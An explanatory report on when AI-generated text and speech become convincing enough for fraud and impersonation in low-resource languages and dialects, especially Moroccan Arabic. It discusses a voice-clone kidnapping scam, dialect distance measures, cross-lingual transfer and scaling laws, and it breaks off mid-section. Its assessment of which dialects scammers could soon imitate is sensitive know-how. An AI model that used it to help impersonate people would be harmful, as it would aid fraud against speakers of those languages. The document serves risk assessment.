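# When AI-Generated Text and Speech Become Good Enough for Misuse in Low-Resource Languages and Dialects

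## What it means for a misuse capability to reach a language

Generative misuse is the use of AI-generated text or speech to defraud, impersonate or deceive people. It works best in English and a handful of other languages, because AI models learn to write and speak from examples and those languages supply by far the most. Speakers of other languages, and of dialects that people rarely write down, have had some protection: outsiders and their software could not imitate them well enough to fool anyone. That protection is the language barrier. How long it holds depends on how fast ability spreads from well-documented varieties to the rest. ("Variety" is the linguist's neutral word for any form of a language, whether people call it a language, a dialect or an accent.)

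A fraud in California shows what voice cloning can do in English. In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from a man who said a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He then played a panicking voice that she recognised as her daughter's. Over the next five hours she wired $5,400 to Mexico, while her daughter was at work. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports that the voice was an AI clone. The police are still investigating, but experiments make that easy to believe. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played British listeners 40 real voices and a clone of each, after screening out clips with audible faults. The listeners judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

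Other listeners have done a little better. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners recognised a cloned voice as artificial about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) also found people better than chance. But when Barrington and her colleagues asked a second group whether two clips came from the same person, that group matched a clone to its original about 80% of the time. That result is more worrying for a fraud that depends on a mother recognising her child, although a mother knows her child's voice far better than a paid stranger does.

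Suppose the family lives in Casablanca and speaks Moroccan Arabic (Darija). *Habibi* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source speech system for a dozen regional kinds of Arabic, which paid native speakers rated from 1 to 5. The Moroccan speech got 3.33 for naturalness and 3.46 for accuracy of the dialect, the lowest of the seven varieties tested. A leading commercial system from ElevenLabs scored about the same, with 3.45 and 3.41. So the Casablanca call would probably sound a little off, unlike the California call. The raters listened at leisure, so their scores can't show whether a terrified parent would notice.

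Is the scarcity of Moroccan data a lasting barrier, then, or only a delay?

### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language or dialect has little text and recorded speech from which a model can learn, while a high-resource one has plenty. Researchers have used the term "low-resource" very loosely. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that apply it to Chinese (1.2 billion speakers), Arabic (422 million), Japanese (126 million) and Finnish. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveys 150 papers, whose definitions variously involve money and politics, the supply of speakers and experts, the available data and tools, and how much say a community has over technology in its language. Lack of data was the most common criterion. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (2020) also uses data to sort languages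 into six classes, based on how much labelled data (such as recordings with transcripts) and unlabelled data they have, regardless of their number of speakers. This narrow definition is the useful one for assessing what models can produce.

Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, has many speakers but little data for training models. According to the national census, HCP's *Recensement Général de la Population et de l’Habitat 2024* (2024), 91.9% of Morocco's 36.8 million people use Darija, or about 34 million speakers. *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to improve how models write Arabic dialects. The main Moroccan collections it could offer were 155 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 50,000 sentences with English translations, and a set of news articles partly in standard Arabic. Leading language models train on trillions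 of tokens. For speech, Chen and colleagues gathered 82 hours of Moroccan recordings, against 921 hours of Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the shared formal Arabic of writing and news. Much of the material came from collections meant for speech recognition, where background noise matters less than it does in training a model to speak.

Do (2025), in *Advancing Inclusive Text-to-Speech for Low-Resource Languages*, puts such gaps down to commerce: companies build what sells, so a language's resources follow its commercial potential more than its number of speakers. The pattern is common. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) counts roughly 2,000 languages, 27% of the total, that are in vigorous daily use and almost absent online. (The paper credits them with "millions of active speakers", which cannot be true of each one, since only a few hundred languages have even a million.)

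People often run together four things that can come apart: few speakers, little data, no standard spelling, and difficulty for foreigners.

Icelandic has a great deal of data despite having fewer than 400,000 speakers. In March 2026, Daðason, Steingrímsson and Hafsteinsson released about six gigabytes of Icelandic text for training language models in *IGC2024-Filtered-2*. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* reports a higher grade of digital support for Cherokee, which has some 2,000 speakers, than for Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

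Inconsistent spelling is a separate problem. Moroccans write Darija in Arabic or Latin letters, as *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, explains with the greeting "Kidayr?" ("How are you?"). If a word has four spellings, a model sees each one a quarter as often, so a small collection of text is effectively even smaller. An official script does not solve this by itself. Tamazight, one of Morocco's Amazigh (Berber) languages, has one called Tifinagh, but only 1.5% of literate Moroccans reported in the census that they could read and write Amazigh in it. *TutlAit v1* (2026), a collection of about 21 hours of Moroccan Tamazight speech, avoided the problem by showing volunteers sentences in standard Arabic and asking them to say each one in Tamazight.

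How hard a language is for foreigners to learn has little to do with whether a model can produce it well enough for misuse. English speakers need years to learn Japanese, which models write fluently. Frisian, spoken in the north of the Netherlands, is fairly easy for Dutch speakers to learn but has little recorded speech suitable for training models. A Dutch-speaking fraudster would therefore find Frisian easier if he relied on his own language skills, but Japanese easier if a model generated the speech.

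### How a model acquires a variety, and how researchers score it

In pretraining, a model adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it can predict a very large body of general data well. A text model learns to predict the next token. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set. Chen and colleagues started with F5-TTS, a speech model pretrained on about 95,000 hours of Chinese and English, and fine-tuned it on MSA and then on the dialects. Its training data included more than a thousand hours of Chinese and English for every hour of Moroccan speech, yet it could still produce Moroccan Arabic, though imperfectly. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, in which training on one variety improves performance in another. Most of the disagreement about how long language barriers will last is about how far this transfer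 goes.

Habibi is a text-to-speech (TTS) system, which turns written text into spoken audio. It can also do zero-shot voice cloning, which means it can use a short recording of someone who was not in its training data to speak new text in that person's voice. Arshad cites a test by the security company McAfee in which three seconds of audio yielded a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. Cloning may therefore require little audio of the person, but the model must already have learned the variety they speak, and the scarcity of Moroccan recordings makes that harder.

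Two measures recur in this research. Word error rate (WER) estimates how intelligible synthetic speech is. Researchers play the speech to an automatic recogniser and compare its transcript with the text that the voice was supposed to speak:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the original text

A WER of 20% means two wrong words in ten, but the figure depends on the recogniser as well as the voice. The general recogniser that Chen and colleagues used got 54% of the words wrong in real Moroccan recordings and about 40% in Habibi's imitations. They think this is mainly because the real recordings were noisier, so the lower figure doesn't show that Habibi speaks better Darija than Moroccans do. For MSA, the same recogniser got 11% wrong on real speech and 8% on synthetic speech. A low WER also doesn't show that speech sounds local, because a recogniser may correctly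 transcribe every word from a voice with an accent that no Moroccan has.

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating that human listeners give speech on a scale from 1 to 5. The Moroccan scores above are MOS ratings from panels of 10 to 20 native speakers. Those panels rated only synthetic speech, so there is no score for real Moroccan speakers to compare them with. A different panel judged each variety, so a small difference between, for example, Moroccan and Saudi scores may reflect stricter listeners.

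### Three conditions of arrival

A misuse has reached a language or dialect when it is practicable there, which takes more than a good model. The output must pass the quality threshold, the lowest quality at which the misuse works, which is lower for a two-line text message than for a long phone call. The people who would misuse the tool must be able to get it. Using it must also be worth the expense and effort, compared with their alternatives. AI voice fraud in English meets all three conditions. On access, Arshad reports that when Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025, four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio after ticking a box to say they had the right to. Even so, only 12% of the scams that Americans reported in a Gallup survey about 2025 involved AI, as far as the victims knew. Older methods may still supply most of the fraud for years after a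 misuse becomes practicable.

Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, meets the conditions of access and payoff, but quality is in doubt. Anyone can download Habibi. In a survey by the security company Kaspersky, Moroccan victims of messaging fraud lost $733 on average (Faouzi, 2026). A few large losses pull that average up, since 36% of the victims lost less than $135, and Kaspersky has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software. Still, the survey shows that criminals already take money from Moroccans. Swindlers who grew up speaking Darija face no language barrier, but AI would make this fraud possible for people who don't speak it and would let local criminals imitate the voices of particular relatives. The research firm Sunergia found that 45% of Moroccans use only Darija, according to Morocco World News, and the census puts illiteracy at 24.8%, so for a large part of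 the country a convincing approach has to be in spoken Darija.

High-quality generation could also exist for a language variety without being widely available. Māori communities in New Zealand claim collective ownership of recordings and texts in their language, which *Translation and data ethics* (2026) describes as a *taonga*, or treasure. If such a community trained an excellent synthetic voice and kept the model to itself, outsiders would not have that capability, at least until somebody built another model from other recordings.

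For Frisian, the doubtful condition is payoff. The Frisian voice that Do put online for anyone to try is quite good in his view, though he reports no formal evaluation. Even if it is good enough to deceive people, it would give a fraudster an advantage over a Dutch voice only when he wanted to pass for a neighbour or a relative. Practically every Frisian speaker also speaks Dutch, so a fraudster can already reach them with a Dutch voice, along with the rest of the Netherlands.

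### The case for a delay and the case for a lasting barrier

Those who expect the barrier to be brief can point to how Do made that voice, with 14 hours of Dutch recordings for pretraining and then 20 minutes of Frisian. If a model can learn most of what it needs from another language, one student can collect the local data. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* argues more bluntly that for any language with millions of speakers the resources are "always out there" and researchers should stop complaining and gather them. Some researchers have done so. *TutlAit v1* found its volunteers through Instagram and LinkedIn, and *Jais 2* assembled 458,000 training examples for Darija, partly by machine-translating English material. Police already assume in their public warnings that the old clues are disappearing. "AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam," an INTERPOL director said in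 October 2026, in The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams*, but his examples were spelling mistakes and clumsy formatting, and he offered no evidence about particular languages.

However, 20 minutes of Frisian helped as much as it did partly because Dutch is so close to it. Robinson and colleagues found that some models in their contest had learned to produce dialect words at the expense of fluency and coherence, and that models which can handle a dialect often slip back into Modern Standard Arabic. Where speakers have never agreed on how to write a variety, a model has no settled usage to copy. Small markets also slow development, and Chen and colleagues themselves see little incentive to develop dialectal Arabic speech. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describes a goalpost that keeps moving for such languages, because technology for English improves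 as well.

The fact that English systems keep improving matters less for fraud than for fairness. Synthetic speech in another language can always lag behind English and still be good enough to deceive its speakers over the phone, because a scam call to Casablanca only has to convince the listener there. Small markets explain why companies neglect a dialect, but a single free release is enough to supply everyone. Habibi, for example, came from researchers in China who had no Moroccan market to serve.

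A shortage of data is harder to dismiss as an explanation, but it doesn't fit Habibi's figures neatly. The training set held more Moroccan speech (82 hours) than Algerian (73), Iraqi (71) or Egyptian (62), yet listeners rated the Moroccan output lowest. Noisy recordings may explain part of this, and they could be replaced within months on a modest budget. The differences between Moroccan Arabic and the standard Arabic on which the model first trained may also contribute, and more recordings would help less with that.

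## How far apart related varieties are

Moroccan Arabic differs by different amounts from standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and neighbouring Algerian Arabic. Linguists can roughly measure these differences. If AI's ability to generate text and speech spreads from well-documented varieties to related ones, these measurements may help predict which varieties it will reach early and which late.

### Dialect continua and political borders

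In much of the world, no sharp line separates one language from the next. Chambers and Trudgill, in *Dialectology*, describe a row of villages, from A to Z, where speech changes slightly from each village to the next. Someone from A understands people in B easily and people in F fairly well, struggles in M and cannot follow the speech in Z, but neighbours always understand each other. Linguists call this a dialect continuum. One stretches from the Portuguese coast to Belgium and down to southern Italy. Another runs from Vienna to Ostend, on the Belgian coast. A Viennese and an Ostender who each kept to their own dialect would not understand each other, but people all along the chain of places between the two cities understand their neighbours.

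Whether people understand each other is not a reliable test of where one language ends and another begins. Swedes, Norwegians and Danes mostly understand each other, yet their languages are counted as three, while German is counted as one language even though some of its speakers cannot understand some others. Chambers and Trudgill conclude that politics, history and culture matter as much as linguistics in determining what counts as a language. Southern Sweden, for example, belonged to Denmark until 1658, and people counted its dialects as Danish. About forty years after Sweden took the territory, they counted the same dialects as Swedish, although the dialects had not changed.

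Local people had come to look to a different standard language. Chambers and Trudgill call this dependence heteronomy. Speakers of a heteronomous dialect regard it as a form of the standard, and they read and write in the standard. A political border is therefore a poor guide to how far apart two varieties are, but it has a large effect on how much text exists in each. Moroccans learn to write standard Arabic at school, so there is little written Darija for such a widely spoken variety. Maltese also descends from Arabic, and only about half a million people speak it. But it has its own spelling, in Latin letters, and is an official language of Malta and the European Union, so officials and translators produce Maltese text every day. People regarded Afrikaans as a form of Dutch until it gained a similar independence in the 1920s.

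### Measuring distance word by word

Researchers usually measure how different two varieties sound by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string of symbols into another. Kessler first applied it to dialects in 1995, in a study of Irish, and Nerbonne, Heeringa and others have since used it to map dialect areas in many countries. In Gooskens's *Mutual Intelligibility between Closely Related Languages* (2024), the chapter *Linguistic and paralinguistic determinants of intelligibility* describes the procedure. The researcher writes the two words being compared in phonetic symbols and lines them up, matching vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. Each substitution, insertion or deletion adds one point to the distance.

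Take the word for "heart", which is *qalb* in Tunis and *gǝlib* in Benghazi, in eastern Libya. (The symbol ǝ stands for the vowel at the start of "about".)

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunis | q | a | l | – | b |
| Benghazi | g | ǝ | l | i | b |
| Change | substitution | substitution | none | insertion | none |

Three changes turn one into the other. Dividing by the number of slots gives the normalised distance, 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. This accounts for word length, since one changed sound matters more in a word of two sounds than in a word of ten.

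Comparing a single word can mislead, because the Maltese word for "heart", *ʔalp* (ʔ is the catch in the middle of "uh-oh"), is 50% away from the Tunis form and the Benghazi word is 60% away, yet Tunisians understand Benghazi speech far better than they understand Maltese. Dialectometry, the measurement of dialect differences by computer, therefore averages over a list of words. "Sun" is *šǝms* in Tunis and *šams* in Benghazi, one change in four slots, or 25%. "Moon" is *gamra* in Tunis and *gǝmar* in Benghazi, three changes in six slots, or 50%. With the 60% for "heart", the average is 45%. A serious comparison needs a much longer list, and repeating it for every pair of places produces a table of distances like the mileage chart in a road atlas.

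Researchers who want to predict comprehension do best to compare only cognates, words with a common origin. "Shoes" is *sabbāt* in Tunis and *kindara* in Benghazi, and any sounds these unrelated words share are coincidental. A separate measure, lexical distance, is the proportion of unrelated words. Some researchers also set a smaller penalty for replacing *s* with the similar *z* than for replacing it with *k*.

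Frisian and Afrikaans show why sound should be measured separately from vocabulary. Van Bezooijen and Gooskens found that well over nine in ten words in both languages had a Dutch cognate, but the average Levenshtein distance from Dutch was 21% for Afrikaans and 34% for Frisian. Dutch readers with no previous exposure to either language could restore four out of five missing words in an Afrikaans newspaper article, but no more than half in a Frisian one. Do built his Frisian voice mostly from Dutch recordings, so the model had to handle differences that make Frisian hard for many Dutch people to understand.

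According to Gooskens's chapter, most studies find a correlation between −0.7 and −0.9 between Levenshtein distance and comprehension. (A correlation of −1 would mean that comprehension falls in a straight line as distance increases, and 0 would mean that there is no linear relationship.) A project covering 57 pairings of European languages found a weaker correlation of −0.66. Without Czech and Slovak, which are so alike that they inflate the result, it was −0.51. At that level, distance explains about a quarter of the variation in comprehension.

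One difficulty in measuring the distance between varieties is that no one knows how much each kind of difference should count. Gooskens, Heeringa and Beijering (2008), in *Phonetic and lexical predictors of intelligibility*, tested how well Danes understood recordings of the fable of the North Wind and the Sun in 18 Scandinavian varieties. Differences in consonants predicted the Danes' understanding well (a correlation of −0.74), and differences in vowels hardly at all (−0.29). Čéplö and colleagues found roughly the opposite in Arabic. That is surprising, because consonants carry the basic meaning of an Arabic word: *kataba* ("write"), *maktabun* ("office") and *kitābun* ("book") share the root *k-t-b*. They suggest that Arabic speakers have learned to cope with variation in consonants because they hear so much of it. Weights that work for Scandinavian varieties may therefore give the wrong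 distances between Arabic ones, such as those of Tunis and Cairo.

Word lists also leave out much of what makes speech sound local:

- **Grammar.** To say that some girls are eating, a Tunisian adds *qāʕdīn*, literally "sitting", to show that the action is under way. A speaker in Benghazi puts a feminine plural ending on the verb instead.
- **Idiom.** A Tunisian may thank a guest for coming with *yaʕtīk saḥḥa*, "may God give you health", where someone in Benghazi says *šukrān*, the ordinary word for "thanks".
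- **Stress and intonation.** A plain string of sounds contains neither. Van Heuven and van Leyden found that Dutch listeners recognised far fewer low-quality synthetic words when the stress fell on the wrong syllable.
- **Fine detail of pronunciation.** Dutch *zoon* and German *Sohn* ("son") have identical phonemic transcriptions and so a distance of zero. Only 21% of the German children in one experiment recognised the Dutch word, probably because a Dutch *z* sounded to them more like the middle consonant of "measure".

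### Testing whether people understand each other

A functional test avoids these problems by playing people recordings and checking what they understood. For *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe*, Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues tested 1,833 young, educated listeners on 16 languages over the internet. They separately analysed listeners who had never studied the test language and had barely heard it, because only those results show how much understanding comes from the similarity between the languages.

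Arabic has had much less of this. Scholars had long asserted that its dialects were, or were not, mutually intelligible, but according to Čéplö, in *Standardizing functional testing of mutual intelligibility in Arabic dialectology*, nobody had tested the matter rigorously before his own pilot project. He and his colleagues took Maltese and the Arabic of Tunis and Benghazi and recruited 24 people in the three places. Each spent about half an hour with a tablet and headphones. They sorted single words into 11 categories such as animals and clothing, translated sentences into their own variety, and answered eight multiple-choice questions about a short text that they heard twice. Silphium Gatherer's *Mutual Intelligibility of Benghazi Arabic, Tunis Arabic, and Maltese* (2015), a blog post by one of the researchers, gives these approximate scores:

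| Listeners from | Hearing Tunis | Hearing Benghazi | Hearing Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunis | – | 80% | 45% |
| Benghazi | 73% | – | 44% |
| Malta | 38% | 38% | – |

The post drew on a draft. In the final version, the Arabic speakers understood about 40% of the Maltese, and the Maltese speakers understood about 30% of the Arabic. With so few listeners, the gap between 73% and 80% may be due to chance, but the drop from neighbouring Arabic dialects to Maltese is too large to dismiss.

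Trentman and Shiri (2020) reported much higher scores in *The Mutual Intelligibility of Arabic Dialects*. They had speakers from Morocco, Egypt, Palestine and Saudi Arabia record passages about someone's daily routine, and added a version in standard Arabic. The 55 native Arabic speakers in their sample scored 96% on their most familiar dialect, 95% on standard Arabic and 89% on unfamiliar dialects.

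The difference probably arose because Trentman and Shiri set an easier test, since it would be odd if Arabs from opposite ends of the region understood each other better than Tunisians and Libyans do. Each passage came with only two multiple-choice questions, such as how Hassan gets to the university. A listener can answer those after catching a few words, whereas translating an isolated sentence requires understanding nearly every word. Trentman and Shiri also excluded anyone who scored zero on standard Arabic or on their own dialect, which raised the averages for both. Their result is good evidence that Arabs can get the gist of simple speech from another region, but not that they would follow a quick conversation between two Moroccans.

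### Why understanding can run one way

Gooskens recounts that until the 1950s, researchers assumed that if two languages were equally different from each other, their speakers would understand each other equally well. They attributed exceptions to measurement error or to outside influences such as experience and attitude. Levenshtein distance is also symmetric, since turning *qalb* into *gǝlib* takes as many changes as the reverse. Yet in many cases one group understands the other better. Danes, for example, understand more Swedish than Swedes understand Danish. But Trentman and Shiri cite a study by Schüppert and Gooskens in which young children showed no such difference, so the adults had probably acquired it through contact, schooling or attitude. Willingness to understand also matters. Chambers and Trudgill mention an African people who said they could not understand a larger neighbour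 that hoped to absorb their territory, while the neighbour claimed to understand them perfectly well.

In the Arab world the best-known imbalance is between Morocco and Egypt. Moroccans have grown up with Egyptian films, songs and television, while few Egyptians hear much Darija, so Moroccans should understand Egyptian more easily than Egyptians understand Moroccan. The evidence is indirect, but it makes this imbalance very plausible. When Trentman and Shiri asked native speakers which dialect Arabs understand most widely, 27 of the 49 who answered named Egyptian alone, and none named a North African one. Speakers of other dialects often expect North Africans to adapt to them, and North Africans usually do. Soliman's doctoral thesis on conversations between Arabs from different countries found that familiarity plays a major role in comprehension. According to Trentman and Shiri's summary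 of this research, speakers understood about half of the words that differed from their own dialect because they had already met them through the media or personal contacts.

This makes the language barrier lower for Moroccans than the distance between the dialects alone would suggest. People in Casablanca can already understand a synthetic voice that speaks good Egyptian Arabic, though nobody there would mistake it for a relative's.

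### The varieties of Arabic

Arabic is a classic case of diglossia, in which a community uses one variety for formal purposes and another for everyday life. The formal variety, Modern Standard Arabic, is the language of most schooling and is largely uniform from Morocco to Oman. People speak dialect with their families and increasingly write it on social media. They also mix the two, using more of the standard when the occasion is more formal or their education allows it. A text message from a son to his mother would sound strange in formal Arabic even if the grammar were correct, so a convincing imitation has to get the mixture right as well as the dialect.

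Arabic dialects vary much more than standard Arabic. The standard consonant *q* may be pronounced as *q*, *g*, *k* or the catch in "uh-oh", depending on the place and sometimes on the word. Robinson and colleagues point out that ISO 639-3, the international list of language codes, has 28 entries for varieties of Arabic. Because the dialects form a continuum, many other counts are also reasonable. Trentman and Shiri used four regional groups.

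The broadest division in Arabic is between the Maghreb, from Libya westwards, and the Mashreq, from Egypt eastwards. Maghrebi verbs take an *n-* prefix for "I", so "I feel" is *nḥiss* in Benghazi, *nḥǝss* in Tunis and *inħoss* in Malta. In Cairo that prefix means "we", so an Egyptian may at first hear "we feel". Even this boundary is blurred, because some dialects of western Egypt use the Maghrebi forms. Western dialects, especially Moroccan, also drop many short vowels that eastern ones keep. If Čéplö and colleagues are right that vowel differences hinder comprehension most in Arabic, the dropped vowels may be one reason why easterners find Moroccan so hard to understand.

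The MADAR corpus, a collection of parallel translations, allows comparison on a finer scale. It includes 2,000 sentences in each of 26 varieties, most of them the dialects of single cities. The sentences are short and conversational because translators produced them from English phrases for travellers. A classifier that Salameh, Bouamor and Habash trained on the corpus in 2018 identified the right variety for about 68% of sentences averaging seven words, compared with about 4% for guessing. With 16 words, it was right more than 90% of the time. A short sentence often fits several cities. For example, "Don't add salt" is *ma tzīdš melḥ* in Tunis and would be nearly the same in Benghazi. A longer passage usually contains something that identifies the city, such as the word for "car", which is *karhba* in Tunis and *sayyāra* in Benghazi. Some of the classifier's success may come from individual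 translators' habits, so it could do worse on messages that people wrote themselves.

### Small steps and small giveaways

These distances support two opposite predictions about AI. One is that models will extend their ability from each dialect to the next along the chain. The dialects of Cairo and Casablanca are far apart, but those of Benghazi, Tunis and Algiers lie between them, and no single step is very long. In the test by Čéplö and colleagues, Tunisian had the highest mutual intelligibility with the other two varieties, as one would expect of a middle link. A model that can already speak Tunisian would only have to learn where Algerian differs. It could also learn from several dialects at once, so data from the places on either side of a town might help it speak that town's dialect, even without recordings from the town itself. If so, models will before long be able to produce any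 dialect with well-documented neighbours, even if nobody collects much data in the dialect itself.

The other prediction is that the last small differences will be the hardest to get right, because people use them to place a stranger. Hoskin, in a doctoral thesis on language tests for asylum seekers, found that Syrians were significantly better than other Arabic speakers at recognising who was Syrian. Outsiders could therefore approve synthetic Syrian speech that Syrians would reject. In Robinson and colleagues' contest, one judge, a Jordanian who had lived in Syria for many years, assessed both the Palestinian and the Syrian text. Such a judge knows the region well but may still miss errors that someone from Aleppo would catch. A model that has learned mostly from a neighbouring dialect will get the shared words right and make its mistakes in the words and sounds that distinguish the two.

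Closeness also makes good training data harder to collect. If a classifier cannot reliably identify the city a seven-word sentence comes from, a developer who gathers short messages from the internet will mix neighbouring dialects, and the model will learn a blend that nobody speaks. Dialect data also gets mixed with the standard language. When Robinson and colleagues inspected a set of Arabic prompts, they found that many labelled as dialect were really in Modern Standard Arabic.

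The two predictions are compatible if distance from a well-documented relative affects how soon a model's output in a variety can be understood, while the supply of clean local data affects how soon that output can pass as a native's. Researchers could test this by playing synthetic speech to local listeners and asking what the speaker said and where the speaker came from. If listeners understood speech in a dialect with close, well-documented neighbours but did not think the speaker was local, closeness would have helped make the speech intelligible without helping it pass as local.

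Tamazight's close relatives are the other Amazigh languages, none of which is high-resource. It is only very distantly related to Arabic, and although it has borrowed many Arabic words, its grammar and basic vocabulary are its own. A model can still transfer general skills from other languages, such as how to produce clear speech, but it must learn nearly everything specific to Tamazight from Tamazight itself, of which the TutlAit collection supplies 21 hours. However, there is no very similar, better-documented language for the model to produce by mistake. A developer can tell at once when it has lapsed into Arabic, but may not notice that a Moroccan Arabic voice has drifted towards Algerian Arabic unless they grew up with one of the two.

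## How writing ability transfers between languages

A text model stores everything it learns in one set of parameters, so training on Egyptian Arabic can change how it writes Moroccan Arabic. The change may improve the Moroccan Arabic or corrupt it, and often does both.

### Shared tokens and shared meanings

A language model processes text only as tokens, which come from a fixed list that a program called a tokeniser builds from sample text before training. When two languages contain the same string of letters, such as *actor* in English and Spanish, they usually share a token for it, and what the model learns about that token in Spanish carries over to English. Arabic dialects share many tokens with Modern Standard Arabic, partly because Arabic spelling normally leaves out short vowels. This also makes the dialects more alike in writing than in speech. For example, *qalb* in Tunis and *gǝlib*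 in Benghazi can both be written with the same three letters.

*False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) measures how much shared tokens matter by comparing 24 small models, each trained on English and one other language. In some models, the two languages shared tokens as usual. In others, the researchers renumbered the tokens so that the languages had none in common. They then used English examples to teach each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it in the other language. With shared tokens, the models were right 74.6% of the time in Spanish and 61.3% in Arabic. Without them, accuracy fell to 42.7% and 32.9%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

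Most of the benefit of sharing tokens between English and Arabic came from tokens that mean the same in both languages. Accuracy in Arabic stayed at 61.1% when the languages shared only those tokens, but was 49.4% when they shared only tokens with different meanings. Many of the useful tokens were English words that Arabic writers mix into their text. Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic share far more vocabulary than English and Arabic do, so transfer between them should be stronger.

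A model can also share meanings between languages that don't share words. It passes text through layers, each of which turns it into a new set of numbers, called a representation. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that these representations start out specific to the input language, converge on a form common to many languages, and become language-specific again near the end. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes the same three stages. A model that has learned from English how to structure a polite reminder can use that knowledge in Arabic, as long as its last layers can produce the Arabic words.

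When language models fail in low-resource languages, the failure often occurs in the last layers, where the model puts a concept into the target language. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) had two models with 8 billion parameters translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, and recorded the word that each layer would have produced if the model had stopped there. More than nine in ten of the correct final answers had already appeared at an earlier layer in another language, most often English. In many of the wrong answers, the model had also found the right concept at an earlier layer but then failed to put it into the target language. Failures of this kind made up over half of all failures in 65% of the language pairs for one model and 78% for the other, and they were the main obstacle when the target language was low-resource.

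That helps explain why models can usually read a small language before they can write it. Software may understand a victim's replies in dialect well before it can answer in that dialect. The two models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Newer models cover more words but still have to go through the same final step.

### Where transfer breaks down

Text in a different script loses most of the tokens it would otherwise share with related languages. When a Moroccan writes Darija in Latin letters instead of Arabic ones, what a model has learned from standard Arabic helps less. An obvious remedy is to convert all text to one alphabet. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) tested this with simple programs trained to recognise a text's topic in one language and tested in another. Across nearly 200 languages,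 average accuracy rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%. A common alphabet cannot help much when the languages use different words. It should do more for Darija, whose two spellings represent the same words.

Tokenisers also favour languages with plenty of text. They give common English words a token each but split words from smaller languages into fragments, which carry less meaning. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares a tokeniser that gives the second language too few tokens with one that gives it a fair share. With the fairer tokeniser, models generally shared more factual knowledge between languages when the second language was German, French or Arabic, though the effect was much weaker for Chinese. Developers choose the token list before pretraining, and people who later fine-tune the model usually keep it, so a dialect tends to be left with the tokens chosen for its standard language.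 Inconsistent spelling adds to the problem, because each spelling of a word may split into different fragments.

The fourth problem is the similarity between a dialect and its standard language. A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token. Many of the words that open a Moroccan Arabic sentence also occur in standard Arabic, and the model's training data contains far more standard continuations of them than Moroccan ones. The overlap that lets the model learn from standard Arabic therefore also makes it more likely to write standard Arabic. This is probably why Robinson and colleagues saw models slip out of dialect.

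### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. The largest public study of how such laws work across languages is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on text in more than 400 languages, and measured the results in 48. Their basic formula is:

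L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D_eff is the effective amount of data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the researchers fit A, B, α and β to their results. The new part is the effective data:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i × S(D_i) + τ_other × S(D_other)

The first term covers the training tokens in the target language. The second adds tokens from a few other languages. Each of these languages has its own weight τ, the number of target-language tokens that one of its tokens is worth. The third term gives all other tokens a single weight. Longpre and colleagues found that the second term worked best with the three languages that most often appeared beside the target in their training mixtures. These are not necessarily the target's closest relatives.

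The function S accounts for repetition. If U is the number of different tokens available in a language and D the number the model reads, counting repeats, then:

S(D) = D, when D is no larger than U

S(D) = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) ÷ λ], when D is larger than U

The first training pass over the text counts in full, and each later pass counts for less than the one before, at a rate set by λ. S never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ), however many passes the model makes.

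Suppose a developer has 155 million tokens in a small language variety, the size of the main Moroccan text collection, and trains the model on them four times. The other inputs are invented for illustration: λ is 0.5, a large related language supplies 20 billion tokens with a weight of 0.05, and the remaining languages supply 100 billion tokens with a weight of 0.002.

| Source | Tokens read | Effective tokens |
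|---|---|---|
| The variety itself | 620 million | 396 million |
| Remaining languages | 100 billion | 200 million |
| **Total without the relative** | | **596 million** |
| Large relative | 20 billion | 1,000 million |
| **Total with the relative** | | **1,596 million** |

Adding text from the related language multiplies the effective data by 2.7, even though each of its tokens contributes only a twentieth as much as a local one. Training repeatedly on the local text could not achieve this, because its contribution is capped at 465 million tokens. The part of the loss that depends on data would fall by only about 23%, assuming the exponent β of 0.26 that Longpre and colleagues found for Swahili.

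A model with a lower loss doesn't necessarily write more convincing dialect, because loss is averaged over all tokens. The model could get better at predicting the words that Moroccan Arabic shares with Standard Arabic and still get the distinctively Moroccan words wrong.

### Which languages help which

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal amounts of the target and a second language. They then compared how many tokens the two models needed to reach the same loss:

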